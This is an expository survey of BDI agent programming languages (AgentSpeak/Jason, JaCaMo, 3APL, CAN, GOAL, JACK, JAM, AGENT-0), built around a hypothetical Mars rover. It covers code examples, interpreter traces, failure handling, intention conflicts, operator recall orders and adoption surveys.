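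People seem to behave like the committed rover. Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had participants steer towards either of two equally desirable destinations in two-dimensional games. Participants kept to their original choice even after an unexpected drift made it the worse one. They also avoided paths that would have kept more than one destination open. A simulated agent driven purely by desire showed neither pattern.

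The same persistence can keep an agent on a course it should abandon. A single-minded rover will keep working to fetch a rock that nobody wants any more, because its strategy doesn't drop a task when the reason for it is gone. A bold rover may be willing to give up an impossible task but not check whether the task is still possible until it has finished its plan. Even an open-minded rover that checks constantly will drive on if its camera has missed the rockfall. To predict when a rover will change course, an operator therefore has to know its commitment strategy, how often it reconsiders and what it currently believes.

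Bratman conjectures that designers of artificial planners may be able to use a simpler standard than the one that suits human beings. They would judge the agent's habits of reconsideration by their overall results, and each decision by whether it follows from good habits. This makes sense when a rover is choosing between rocks, because an occasional mistake does little harm. It is a poor standard for a recall order, which an operator may send only once, so the designer has to exempt the order from the commitment strategy that governs the rest of the rover's work.

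## How is an agent written in AgentSpeak, and how does the program run?

In 1996 Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L), now usually called AgentSpeak, a small language meant to close the gap between BDI logic and BDI programs. The logic treated beliefs and intentions as operators in formulas, whereas PRS and its successors stored them as data. Rao reduced PRS to its essentials and described how the resulting programs run, so that theorists could define beliefs and intentions in terms of the data a program holds.

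Rafael Bordini and Álvaro Moreira later defined what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to believe or intend something. The agent believes a statement if the statement follows from its stored beliefs, and it intends a goal if a plan for that goal is on one of its stacks. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) explains that earlier standards for messages between agents defined "tell" partly by what the sender believes, which nobody could check when the sender was, say, an old piece of software with an agent wrapped around it. One can check what an AgentSpeak agent believes by inspecting its stored beliefs, but the definitions strictly cover only AgentSpeak agents.

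### Writing the rover program

An AgentSpeak program consists of initial beliefs and a plan library. The notation below comes from Jason, an open-source interpreter for an extended version of the language that also allows initial goals.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `at(base)` | A belief: the rover is at base |
| `!reach(site)` | An achievement goal: bring it about that the rover is at the site |
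| `?at(X)` | A test goal: look up where the rover is and call the answer X |
| `+blocked(north)`, `-blocked(north)` | Events: the rover has gained or lost this belief |
| `+!reach(site)` | An event: the rover has a new goal |

Plans have the same three parts as in PRS, written `trigger : context <- body`. A plan without a context condition is always usable. Semicolons separate the actions, goals and belief updates in the body. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables.

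Here is a program for the rover, with eight plans:

```
sample(rock1, site).        // initial belief
!collect(rock1).            // initial goal

@p1  +!collect(R) : sample(R,P)
       <- !reach(P); pick_up(R); !reach(base); drop(R).

@p2  +!reach(P) : at(P).
@p3  +!reach(P) : not blocked(north) <- drive(north,P); !reach(P).
@p4  +!reach(P) : not blocked(south) <- drive(south,P); !reach(P).

@p5  +blocked(W) : not photographed(W)
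       <- aim_camera(W); photograph(W); +photographed(W).

@p6  +sample(R,P)[source(operator)] <- !collect(R).

@p7  -!reach(P)   <- .wait(60000); !reach(P).
@p8  -!collect(R) <- .send(operator, tell, not_collected(R)).
```

The action `drive` takes the rover one leg along the named route, so p3 and p4 set the same goal again afterwards. The repetition ends with p2, which has no body because a rover already at P has nothing left to do. When a rockfall blocks a route, p5 has the rover photograph it for the geologists and note that it has done so. The last three plans use features that Jason adds. If the operator reports a new sample, p6 sends the rover to collect it. The other two plans handle failure. Under p7 the rover waits a minute and tries again, and under p8 it gives up and tells the operator.

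Programmers set an agent's commitment strategy by writing plans like these, since AgentSpeak has no built-in setting for it. Plan p7 makes the rover close to blindly committed to reaching a place, because it keeps trying until it believes it has arrived. Under p8, the rover abandons a rock after one failed attempt to pick it up.

### One turn of the interpreter

Vieira and colleagues define the reasoning cycle as a set of formal rules. In outline, and with perception included, one cycle goes like this:

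1. Compare the latest percepts with the stored beliefs. Add what is new, remove what the sensors no longer report, and put an event in the queue for each change.
2. Process one message from the mailbox.
3. Pick one event from the queue.
4. Find the *relevant* plans, those whose trigger matches the event.
5. Keep the *applicable* ones, whose context conditions follow from the agent's current beliefs.
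6. Pick one applicable plan. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If it came from a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the intention that set the subgoal.
7. Pick one intention and execute one step of its topmost plan.
8. Remove any plan that has finished, along with the goal it achieved.

The programmer supplies the *selection functions* that pick the event, the plan and the intention.

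An action step sends a command to the motors or the camera. A belief update changes the stored beliefs and creates an event. For an achievement goal, the interpreter puts an event such as `+!reach(site)` in the queue and suspends the whole intention until a later cycle picks that event and finds a plan for it. For a test goal, the interpreter looks for an answer among the beliefs. If it finds none, it creates an event so that a plan can find the answer by other means, such as asking another agent.

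### Six cycles of the rover

Suppose the site is two legs away, and the first leg of the north route ends on a ridge. From there the rover sees that a rockfall has blocked the rest of the route, but it can still cross to the south route. Suppose also that every action finishes and returns its result before the next cycle starts.

In the trace, the rover handles the oldest event first, uses the first applicable plan, and alternates between intentions, as Jason usually does. A and B are the rover's two intentions, each shown as a stack with the topmost plan first. The table leaves out the belief about the sample, which doesn't change, and events for which the program has no plan, such as a change in `at`.

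| Cycle | Beliefs | Event and plan | Step executed | Stacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `at(base)` | `+!collect(rock1)`, p1 | A: `!reach(site)` | A: p1 (suspended) |
| 2 | `at(base)` | `+!reach(site)`, p3 | A: `drive(north,site)` | A: p3, p1 |
| 3 | `at(ridge)`, `blocked(north)` | `+blocked(north)`, p5 | A: `!reach(site)` | A: p3, p1 (suspended); B: p5 |
| 4 | `at(ridge)`, `blocked(north)` | `+!reach(site)`, p4 | B: `aim_camera(north)` | A: p4, p3, p1; B: p5 |
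| 5 | `at(ridge)`, `blocked(north)` | none | A: `drive(south,site)` | A: p4, p3, p1; B: p5 |
| 6 | `at(site)` | none | B: `photograph(north)` | A: p4, p3, p1; B: p5 |

The new belief in cycle 3 starts intention B and changes how the rover continues with A. In cycle 2 the interpreter chose the north route, but in cycle 4 the context condition of p3 fails, so the interpreter chooses the south route. The rover switches routes mid-journey without a rule written for that purpose, because the interpreter chooses a plan for each subgoal only when the subgoal comes up.

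However, the interpreter tests a context condition only at that moment. If the rocks had fallen during the drive in cycle 2, the new belief would not have stopped the drive.

The photograph failed because the rover aimed its camera from the ridge in cycle 4, drove away in cycle 5 and took the picture at the site in cycle 6. In cycle 8 it will store the false belief `photographed(north)`, so p5 will never apply to that rockfall again. Each plan is sensible on its own, but the interpreter interleaved them in a way that caused the mistake.

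In cycle 6, the rover can't see the rockfall from the site, so the interpreter deletes `blocked(north)`, and the rover will choose the north route again on the way home. To prevent this, p5 would have to add its own belief about the rockfall, because beliefs that a plan adds remain until a plan removes them.

### Choices outside the program text

Rao's language has the three selection functions but does not fix what they do. Bordini and Hübner (2007), in *Jason*, the interpreter's manual, therefore treat the choices in the original language as non-deterministic. Jason makes them definite by supplying default functions in Java, which a programmer can replace. Changing any one row of this table, with everything else as before, gives a rover with the same eight plans:

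| Choice | Jason's default | Alternative | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Oldest first | Newest first | None, because only one event is ever waiting |
| Plan | First applicable plan in the program | Prefer p4 to p3 | The rover leaves by the south route in cycle 2 |
| Intention | Take turns, one step each | Newest first | The rover photographs the rockfall in cycle 4 and drives on in cycle 7 |
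| Perception | Every cycle | Every fifth cycle | The rover drives north into the rockfall in cycle 4 |

If the rover runs its newest intention first, it completes B without interruption. It aims, takes the picture and makes its note in cycles 3 to 5. In cycle 6 it resumes A and sets the goal `!reach(site)`, and in cycle 7 it drives south. The photograph is now good, but the journey takes two cycles longer.

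If the rover perceives only every fifth cycle, it checks its sensors in cycle 1 and next in cycle 6. In between, it has no belief about a rockfall, so p3 still applies when the goal comes up in cycle 4. Bordini and Hübner offer this setting for environments that change little, because checking the sensors takes time.

Event order made no difference in this example, but it matters when many events arrive at once. Suppose the program also had a plan for responding to each new rock, and the rover came over a ridge and saw thirty of them. The interpreter handles one event per cycle, so if `+!reach(site)` joined the queue behind those thirty events, the rover would spend thirty cycles handling rocks before it resumed its journey. When one observation produces several events, their order depends on the code that reports the percepts, which is not part of the AgentSpeak program.

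Even with every default in place, a fraction of a second's difference in the motor software can decide whether the photograph is usable. Bordini and Hübner explain that an intention stays suspended until the agent receives feedback on its action. In the trace, feedback from the first drive arrived before cycle 3 began, so A was ahead of B in the queue. If it had arrived just after B joined, B would have gone first. The rover would then have aimed in cycle 3, taken the photograph in cycle 5 and driven on in cycle 6.

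People who know Jason well can be unsure of its defaults. In *The Jason Interpreter*, a university lecture, Williams gives "first-in first-out" as the default for choosing an intention, but later tells students that he is "pretty convinced" the structure is last-in first-out. Last-in first-out fits the order within an intention, where the newest plan is on top and runs first. Between intentions, the default is round-robin, with one element of a plan body per turn, according to Jason's page on concurrency, and this is closer to first-in first-out.

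That page also describes a way to protect a sequence of steps. If the programmer labels p5 `@p5[atomic]`, no other intention runs between the plan's steps, so the rover can't drive off before taking the picture. Programmers have to use the label sparingly, because an atomic plan also delays any intention that deals with an emergency.

Interleaving can cause more serious problems than a spoiled photograph. Suppose the operator reports a second sample while the rover is on its way to the first. Plan p6 starts another collecting intention, and the two intentions take turns. The rover drives a leg towards one rock, then a leg towards the other, and may reach neither. AgentSpeak has no construct for marking the two goals as conflicting.

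Predicting the rover's next action therefore requires knowing the program, the selection functions, the interpreter's settings, the current queues and the timing of percepts and reports. Together these determine the next step exactly, but few operators will know the timing. Jason can also run in an asynchronous mode, in which sensing, deliberating and acting happen at the same time. This makes better use of multiple processors, but the eight steps no longer run in sequence.

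### What Jason adds to the language

**Sources of beliefs.** Jason labels each belief with its sources. A belief carries `source(percept)` if the agent sensed it, `source(self)` if one of the agent's own plans added it, and the sender's name if it came in a message. A plan can require particular sources. For example, a plan with the context condition `blocked(north)[source(percept),source(rover2)]` applies only if this rover has seen the rockfall and rover2 has reported it. The belief must have every listed source, but it may have others too. This is why p6 ignores the initial belief about rock1, which has the source `self`.

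In p3, `not blocked(north)` means only that the rover has no belief that the route is blocked, and it may never have looked. Jason also supports strong negation, so the rover can hold the belief `~blocked(north)`, meaning that the route is clear. A more cautious p3 would require `~blocked(north)`, and another plan could test for `not blocked(north) & not ~blocked(north)` and send the rover to look. Jason does not check beliefs for consistency, so careless code can leave an agent believing that a route is both blocked and clear.

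**Failure events.** The simplified rules of Vieira and colleagues discard a goal for which no plan applies. In Jason, a failed action or a goal without an applicable plan produces an event such as `-!reach(site)`, which a plan like p7 can handle. According to Jason's FAQ, the event carries the line of the program where the failure occurred and a label for the cause, such as `error(action_failed)` or `error(no_applicable)`, so the programmer can write a separate plan for each cause. If no plan handles the event, the failure passes down the stack to the goal that needed the failed one. If nothing there handles it either, the interpreter drops the whole intention and prints a message. A programmer can also set a deadline. The goal `!reach(site)[hard_deadline(600000)]` fails if the rover has not achieved it within ten minutes.

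**Internal actions.** An ordinary action such as `drive` changes the world, whereas an internal action, which has a dot in its name, runs Java code inside the agent. Jason comes with a library of internal actions, including `.send`, `.print` and `.wait`, and programmers can write their own. Internal actions can appear in context conditions as well as in plan bodies. They are convenient for calculations that would be clumsy in AgentSpeak. But their Java code has access to the agent's entire current state, which weakens the claim that a reader can see what the agent might do from its plans alone.

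**Communication.** Agents label each message with its purpose. *Tell* gives the receiver a belief, *achieve* gives it a goal, and *unachieve* asks it to drop one. *Ask* requests information, and the sender can suspend the intention that sent it until the answer arrives. *Tell-how* sends a plan, which the receiver adds to its library. Jason added *signal* in 2019, which creates an event without storing a belief. Repeating a signal therefore creates another event, while repeating a *tell* from the same sender adds nothing new.

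Before an agent acts on a message, it uses a *social acceptance function* to decide whether to process it. Vieira and colleagues intend this function to check, for example, whether the sender has enough authority to give orders. Jason's default accepts everything, and a comment in the code describes the result as a "docile and benevolent agent". This is convenient for a demonstration, but in a rover on an open radio link it would let any sender add goals or even new plans, and the original program would then no longer fully describe what the rover might do. An operator's recall order would arrive in the same mailbox as everyone else's messages.

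### JaCaMo and the state of both projects

AgentSpeak describes the inside of one agent. If several rovers share a charging station, each rover's program has to include its own account of how the station works and who may use it next. *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2013) presents JaCaMo, a platform that moves these details out of the individual agents. JaCaMo combines Jason with two other systems, CArtAgO for the shared environment and Moise for the organisation.

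In CArtAgO, the programmer builds the environment from *artifacts*, objects that agents can use and observe. A charging station might have an operation `dock` and an observable property `free`. A rover that watches the station receives `free` as a belief, and a change in the property can trigger the rover's plans like any other event. The station can enforce a limit of one rover at a time, even if a rover's program is faulty.

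Moise describes groups, roles and norms. One rover might be a scout and another a carrier, with a norm that obliges the carrier to fetch each sample the scout reports. The obligation does not control the carrier's motors directly, so the carrier still needs a plan that responds to it, and that plan has to compete with the rover's other intentions. The organisation contributes to predictability by stating explicitly what each agent ought to do, which an operator can compare with what the agent does.

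Jason dates from January 2004 and is still available under an open-source licence. The newest version in the release notes of Jason (2024) is 3.3, of 21 February 2024, which switched to a lighter kind of Java thread so that thousands of agents can run at once. Version 3.0, released in 2021, changed the language more. According to Jason's *Releases*, it added sub-plans within plans, and a condition under which the agent drops a goal. That condition partly compensates for the interpreter testing a context condition only once. The JaCaMo website announces version 1.2, whose main new feature is a command-line tool for creating and running applications. The site's latest dated news items are from 2023.

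## How do other BDI languages treat goals, failure and competing intentions?

Most BDI languages work much like AgentSpeak. Logan, in *An Agent Programming Manifesto* (2016), finds that in nearly all of them the agent selects ready-made plans according to events and its current beliefs, and has some way of dealing with a failed plan. The languages differ in what they treat as a goal, what happens after a failure and how they share time between intentions.

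JACK is a commercial extension of Java, and Jadex adds BDI reasoning to JADE, a Java platform. GOAL, 3APL and 2APL began as research languages. CAN, short for Conceptual Agent Notation, is a small notation for studying how such languages should behave.

### Goals to do and goals to be

A *procedural goal* is something to do, such as `collect(rock1)`. A *declarative goal* is a state to bring about, such as `at(rock1,base)`. Most languages support only one kind, according to *BDI Agent Architectures*, a 2020 survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan. PRS, JACK, Jadex, Jason and the original 3APL have procedural goals, while GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL have declarative ones.

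Suppose the rover is halfway to the site when a second rover brings Rock1 to base and reports that the rock is there. With a procedural goal, the first rover stores the new belief and drives on. It reaches the site, tries to pick up the missing rock, and fails. With a declarative goal, the new belief matches the goal, so the rover drops the goal and its plan for achieving it.

The declarative rover avoids a wasted trip, but it stops halfway to the site with nothing to do, because the drive home was part of the plan it dropped. To return, it needs a separate goal of being at base. The programmer also has to choose the right goal state. If the goal were "this rover holds Rock1", the report would not satisfy it, and the rover would keep driving to the site.

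A programmer can get some of this behaviour from procedural goals, but it takes work. Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, shows that the original 3APL needs a separate rule for each stage the plan may have reached. For the rover, the rules would be:

```
drive(site); pick_up(rock1); drive(base); drop(rock1)  ←  at(rock1,base) | nil
             pick_up(rock1); drive(base); drop(rock1)  ←  at(rock1,base) | nil
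                             drive(base); drop(rock1)  ←  at(rock1,base) | nil

drop(rock1)  ←  at(rock1,base) | nil
```

Each rule replaces the remaining steps on the left with the empty plan, `nil`, if the rover believes that Rock1 is at base. The third rule would also cancel the drive home, so a careful programmer would leave it out.

Jason programmers can instead use standard patterns of plans. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, gives patterns for several types of declarative goal. Plan p2 in the rover's AgentSpeak program does a little of this by making `!reach(P)` succeed at once if the rover is already at P.

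### A goal with two ways to end

CAN combines both kinds of goal. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), write a goal as Goal(s, P, f), where s is the state the agent wants, P is a set of plans for reaching it and f is a condition for giving up. The agent handles it like this:

1. If s already holds, the goal succeeds without any action. If f holds, the goal fails.
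2. Otherwise the agent starts a plan from P and checks s and f before every step. It abandons the plan as soon as either becomes true.
3. If the plan ends and neither s nor f holds, the agent starts again with P. It does this whether the plan failed or ran to its last step.

The third rule matters when the rover's gripper fails to pick up the rock. A rover with a procedural goal may drive home, open its empty gripper and treat the goal as achieved, whereas a CAN rover detects that Rock1 isn't at base and goes back for it. But Winikoff and colleagues prove that the goal ends if and only if s or f becomes true. If Rock1 has fallen down a crevasse and f doesn't cover that case, the rover will keep driving between base and site until its battery runs out. An operator therefore knows which conditions can end a CAN goal, but can't predict how many trips the rover will make or whether the goal will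 end at all.

The condition f also suits a recall order, because CAN checks it for as long as the agent pursues the goal, whereas Jason tests a context condition only when it selects a plan. The programmer must attach "recalled" to the outermost goal, so that CAN stops everything below that goal and skips the alternatives. If only an inner goal has it, such as getting hold of Rock1, that goal fails and the rover tries another way of collecting the rock.

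Declarative goals are also easier to combine than procedures. Khan points out that a programmer with one procedure for cleaning the camera and another for charging the battery must write a third to achieve both together. With declarative goals, "camera clean and battery full" is another state the agent can have as a goal. Separate goals need not be achieved at the same time, so a rover programmed in GOAL can have both "at site 1" and "at site 2" as goals and visit the sites in turn.

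### Keeping the battery charged

A *maintenance goal* is a state to keep true. The agent adopts a plan when the state stops holding, or when a warning condition, such as a charge below 20%, shows that it soon will. PRS had maintenance goals but AgentSpeak left them out, according to *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020).

*Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes a Mars rover that always keeps enough charge to get back to base, which is safer than using a fixed threshold. If driving uses 10% of the battery per kilometre, a rover 2 km from base with 40% left should not go to Rock1, 1.5 km further out in the same direction, because getting there and then back to base would take 50%.

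| Rule | What the rover does |
|---|---|
| Go home when the charge falls to 20% | Reaches the rock with 25%, turns to the rule at 20% with 3 km still to go, and stops 1 km short of base |
| Go home when the charge is only just enough to get there | Turns back after 1 km, without the rock, and arrives with an empty battery |
| Work out the whole trip in advance | Finds that the trip needs 50% and does not set out |

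The last rule requires an estimate of what each plan will use. Harland and colleagues calculate such estimates and update them as the agent works. They argue that if an agent can foresee that fetching the rock would break the maintenance goal, it is rational to suspend or abort the fetching. The estimates also indicate how close each goal is to completion, so an agent that must drop a goal can keep the one that is almost finished.

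### What happens when a plan fails

Suppose the rover has reached Rock1 and its gripper slips. The programmer has supplied two plans for collecting a rock and three for getting hold of one:

```
collect(R)   C1   drive to R; hold(R); drive home; drop R
             C2   drive to R; chip a piece off R; drive home; drop the piece

hold(R)      H1   grip from above
             H2   grip from the side        if the ground is level
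             H3   dig R out, then grip it   if the battery is over half full
```

JACK and CAN try other plans automatically:

1. H1 fails, so the interpreter looks for another applicable plan for `hold(rock1)`.
2. The ground slopes, which rules out H2. The battery is over half full, so the rover digs the rock out under H3. The gripper slips again.
3. No plans for `hold(rock1)` remain, so that goal fails, and C1 fails with it.
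4. The interpreter returns to the parent goal, `collect(rock1)`, and selects C2. The rover is already at the rock, so it chips off a piece and drives home.

CAN treats an ordinary procedural goal this way. If the programmer had written `hold(rock1)` in the form Goal(s, P, f), the rover would return to H1 at step 3 and would not reach C2 until f became true.

3APL can instead rewrite the running plan. When the gripper slips, the rest of the plan is to grip the rock, drive to base and drop it. One rule can deal with this:

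```
grip(R); drive(base); drop(R)  ←  slipped(R) | chip(R); drive(base); drop(piece(R))
```

The rule's left side matches the remaining steps, and the rover believes that its gripper slipped, so the interpreter replaces those steps with the ones on the right. The rover chips off a piece straight away, without digging. De Silva and colleagues note that such rules, which Jadex also has, allow a better-informed recovery because they can refer to the agent's remaining steps. But the rule applies to any plan that reaches the same three steps, including plans that another programmer adds later. Predicting what the rover will do therefore requires comparing every rule with every possible remainder of every plan.

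Other systems leave recovery to the programmer. In Jason, the programmer writes failure plans, like the one that makes the rover report an uncollected rock. JAM, a BDI system for mobile agents, attaches a failure procedure to each plan. No other intention can interrupt this procedure, and it cannot set sub-goals, so it suits tidying up, such as opening the gripper and folding the arm. The operator can read exactly what the rover will do, but the rover cannot recover from failures that the programmer overlooked.

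When a plan fails, JACK and CAN both try another automatically. JACK can choose from a list of the plans that applied when the goal arose, while CAN checks the plans' conditions again. Suppose the rover's battery is at 55% when it first tries to grip the rock and at 48% when it gives up. It would start digging with too little charge if it used the earlier list, but not if it checked again. Neither language retries a plan instance that has failed, even if the cause has gone, for example if the gripper slipped on frost that has since melted. Each alternative plan also increases the number of possible runs that a tester has to consider.

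A failure in one branch of a plan can also affect branches running in parallel. Suppose the rover is driving home in one branch and sending photographs in another, and the transmission fails. JACK lets the programmer choose whether the drive also stops or continues to its end. In both cases, the whole plan fails.

### Intentions that defeat each other

By default, Logan reports, most BDI languages let intentions take turns and ignore possible conflicts between them. Suppose the rover has these two intentions late in the day:

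- **A:** face east, send the first half of a file, send the second half.
- **B:** face west, take one photograph of the sunset, take another.

The antenna works only when the rover faces east, and the camera can capture the sunset only when the rover faces west. If a step fails, the intention restarts from its first step.

| Cycle | Intention | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Face east | Rover faces east |
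| 2 | B | Face west | Rover faces west |
| 3 | A | Send first half | Fails |
| 4 | B | First photograph | Succeeds |
| 5 | A | Face east | Rover faces east |
| 6 | B | Second photograph | Fails |
| 7 | A | Send first half | Succeeds |
| 8 | B | Face west | Rover faces west |
| 9 | A | Send second half | Fails |
| 10 | B | First photograph | Succeeds |

After cycle 10 the rover is in the same position as after cycle 4, so it repeats the last six cycles until the sun sets. Both plans are correct, and either would finish in three cycles if the other waited. Jason and 2APL let the programmer label both plans atomic, but the programmer would first have to notice the conflict.

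One remedy is to find conflicts before the agent runs. Winikoff and colleagues say that a goal *necessarily* involves the sub-goals that occur in every plan for it, and *possibly* involves those that occur in at least one. If every plan for sending the file includes facing east and every plan for the photographs includes facing west, the two goals necessarily conflict. If the rover could also send the file through a satellite overhead, without turning, the goals would only possibly conflict, and the rover could avoid the conflict by choosing that plan.

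An agent also needs to check the total resources its goals require, because comparing sub-goals in pairs can miss a shortage. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, an agent has 50 units of energy. A new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two sub-goals that need 25 each. The new goal and either sub-goal together need 45 units, which the agent has, but all three need 70.

John Thangarajah and colleagues later developed a method of this kind, which de Silva and colleagues describe. The agent uses summaries prepared in advance to judge whether a new goal is safe or whether it possibly or definitely conflicts with its current intentions. It defers a goal that it can't achieve without conflict, so the rover would send its file and then photograph the sunset. Because the method schedules whole plans, it may delay a long plan when only one step conflicts.

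Yuan Yao and colleagues use *Monte-Carlo tree search* to schedule an agent's intentions one action at a time. Before each action, the agent simulates many ways of interleaving its intentions, exploring the promising ones further. It then runs the next action of the intention that did best.

The six steps of A and B can interleave in 20 ways, but only two work: all of A before B, or all of B before A. Suppose the rover has just turned to face east. If its next step continues A, one of the four possible orders for the steps after that succeeds, whereas if it switches to B, none of the six possible orders does. A few simulations are enough to show that it should continue with A.

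The search can also find ways for one intention to help another. If the rover can't pick up Rock1 because its gripper is full, ordinary failure handling would abandon the plan. But the search may find that another intention is about to put down the rock the gripper is holding, and run that one first.

Both remedies depend on a description of what each action needs and changes, so they can go wrong in the same way as Shakey's model. Anyone can work out the turn-taking in the table above by hand, whereas predicting the next step of the tree search requires a copy of the agent's simulations, including their random choices. But the rover that searches is much more likely to finish both jobs, so an operator who cares about the outcome may find it more predictable.

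Turn-taking handles a recall poorly. If the rover has one other active intention, it drives home only every second cycle, and the other intention may drive it somewhere else. JAM instead runs the intention with the highest utility, which depends on the intention's goals and plans, so a programmer can rank returning to base above everything else.

### Ready-made plans and plans made on the spot

All the failure-handling methods above use steps that a programmer wrote in advance. If the rover's gripper jams and the plan library doesn't cover that case, a planner might find that the rover can push the rock home with its bumper.

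*Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and De Silva, 2015) surveys systems that combine the two approaches. The agent normally uses its plan library and calls a planner when no ready-made plan has worked. It can also call the planner to make a ready-made plan usable. For example, if the plan for picking up Rock1 requires an empty gripper, the planner may find somewhere to put down the rock the rover is holding.

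Speed was the original reason for avoiding planners, but it now matters less. Logan estimates that available computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1987, when Georgeff and Lansky published their case for PRS, and 2016. By 2012, the best planners could solve over half the problems from an international competition in less than a tenth of a second, though harder problems can still take far longer.

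The stronger reason to keep a library is that an operator can read every method in it. With a planner, the operator knows only the individual actions. A rover with ten actions has a million sequences of six steps, and the planner may choose any that reaches the goal according to its model. An operator who doesn't want the rover to push rocks with its bumper has to forbid it explicitly.

As a compromise, a hierarchical planner looks ahead but builds its plans only from methods that a programmer supplied for breaking tasks into smaller ones. It can discover in advance that one method leads to a dead end, but it cannot invent a new method such as the bumper trick. An agent could also show the operator a new plan before carrying it out, if there is time to wait for an answer.

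Bordini and colleagues want to build planning, machine learning and other AI techniques into BDI agents. They expect developers to supply strategy, advice and norms instead of programming exactly what an agent will do in every situation. This would make agents more capable, but it would also make BDI programs harder to inspect.

### Which languages do what, and who uses them?

| Design choice | Option | Languages |
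|---|---|---|
| Goals | Procedural | PRS, JACK, Jadex, Jason, original 3APL |
| | Declarative | GOAL, 2APL, later 3APL |
| | Both in one construct | CAN |
| Failure | Recovery written by the programmer | Jason, JAM |
| | Automatic trial of another plan | JACK, CAN |
| | Rules that rewrite the running plan | 3APL, Jadex |
| Next intention | Taking turns, or first come, first served | JACK, Jason |
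| | Highest utility | JAM |
| | The programmer's ranking of goals | 3APL |
| Source of plans | Library | The usual choice in BDI languages |
| | Library and planner | Systems in the survey by Meneguzzi and De Silva |

Few deployed systems seem to use any of these languages. Logan's review of the evidence begins with a 2008 online survey by Virginia and Frank Dignum, which drew only 25 responses, 84% of them about academic projects with industrial prototypes or deployments. Two of the projects (8%) had led to large-scale deployment, and 56% had produced a prototype or laboratory demonstration. Developers had used no agent language in 40% of the projects. Another 20% used Jade or Jadex, and one project used JACK, so at most 24% used a BDI language. Nobody reported using Jason or 2APL.

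A larger survey by Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer in 2014 covered 152 applications, 46 of them mature. Only 10% of the mature applications clearly used a BDI platform, and all of those used JACK. Müller and Fischer caution that their call for participation emphasised multi-agent systems and that they lacked platform information for some applications, so the true share may be higher. Still, BDI languages had only a small niche in both surveys.

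Evidence that these languages save work is also thin. The air-combat team could change tactics much more quickly, but this was a single project, and the team was modifying an existing system. Logan argues that the time programmers spend learning the BDI style may cancel out any saving, especially for simple agents they could write in an ordinary language.

Researchers disagree about why few people have adopted agent programming languages. Michael Winikoff points to the lack of ways to assure that agent systems will behave properly, and recommends that researchers stop designing new languages and work on interaction between agents. Koen Hindriks calls for better tools, easier programming and better performance. Logan thinks both miss the main problem, that the languages leave the hardest decisions to the programmer, such as which intention to run, how to resolve conflicts and when to drop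 a goal. Mainstream event-driven programming already offers much of what the languages do provide.

Logan's explanation fits the example of the rover that turned east and west until sunset, since a language that only alternates between intentions gives little help with such problems. But the explanation is hard to test. Methods for scheduling intentions existed when he wrote, but popular platforms had not adopted them, so nobody could say whether they would have attracted more users. Assurance may matter at least as much to a company responsible for its rover's behaviour.

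These adoption figures are more than ten years old. In 2020, Bordini and colleagues reported that research had moved away from new languages towards testing, debugging and making existing platforms robust enough for real-world programming. That work addresses several of the complaints, but it doesn't show that more companies have adopted the languages.

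## Which agent languages are built on logic or commitments instead of BDI plans?

Some agent languages do not use a library of BDI plans. An AGENT-0 program consists mainly of rules for accepting commitments. A Concurrent MetateM program is a set of formulas in temporal logic, which the interpreter tries to make true as it runs. A Golog program is an outline with gaps, and the interpreter fills them by reasoning about the effects of each action.

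### Commitments in AGENT-0

*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) proposes a specialised form of object-oriented programming. Each object is an agent whose state consists of beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and its messages have fixed types, such as informing and requesting. The design leaves out desires and treats a decision as a commitment that an agent makes to itself. Shoham built a small language, AGENT-0, to try out the idea.

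This fragment lets the rover accept requests from people it trusts:

```
CAPABILITIES
  ((DO ?t drill)       true)
  ((DO ?t drive_home)  (NOT ((CMT ?x) (DO ?t drill))))

INITIAL BELIEFS
  (0 (trusted operator))    (0 (trusted scientist))

COMMITMENT RULES
  (COMMIT (?a REQUEST (DO ?t ?action))     ; message condition
          (B (now (trusted ?a)))           ; mental condition
          (?a (DO ?t ?action)))            ; commitment to ?a
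```

B means "believes", CMT means "is committed to", and names that begin with a question mark are variables. The rover can always drill, but it can drive home at time t only if it has not promised anyone that it will drill then.

At regular intervals, say once a minute, the interpreter runs through this cycle:

1. Read the new messages and update the beliefs. Remove commitments that the rover has become unable to carry out, and any that the sender has cancelled with an UNREQUEST message.
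2. Find the commitment rules whose message condition matches a new message and whose mental condition holds. Adopt the commitment if the rover is capable of the action and has not committed itself to refrain from it.
3. Carry out the commitments whose time has come, after testing the capability conditions again.

| Time | New message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The scientist requests drilling at 10:05 | The rover commits |
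| 10:02 | A stranger requests a drive home at 10:03 | No commitment, because the mental condition fails |
| 10:03 | The operator requests a drive home at 10:05 | No commitment, because the rover has promised to drill then |
| 10:04 | The operator requests a drive home at 10:06 | The rover commits |
| 10:05 | None | The rover drills |
| 10:06 | None | The rover drives home |

The operator's first recall order fails because the scientist asked earlier. If the programmer had attached the restriction to drilling instead of driving home, the rover would have accepted the order at 10:03 and skipped the drilling. The rover also refuses without telling anyone. Similarly, in Shoham's airline booking example, a passenger has to ask whether a booking went through.

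A commitment rule can add commitments but can't remove them. It is therefore safer to send the recall as information. If every capability except driving home requires the rover not to believe it has been recalled, the new belief makes the interpreter remove all the other commitments at once. A second rule can then commit the rover to driving home.

AGENT-0 agents believe whatever anyone tells them. Shoham calls them "completely gullible" and says a fuller language would need a theory of authority. A stranger could recall this rover, or first tell it that the stranger is trusted and then request anything.

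The cycle's timing is predictable only because Shoham assumes that each pass takes less time than the interval between passes. Commitments also cover only actions the agent can perform directly, so AGENT-0 agents do no planning. PLACA, a successor by Becky Thomas, adds a planner. Khan reports that this planner can request several uninterrupted cycles while incoming messages wait in a queue, so a recall order would be delayed.

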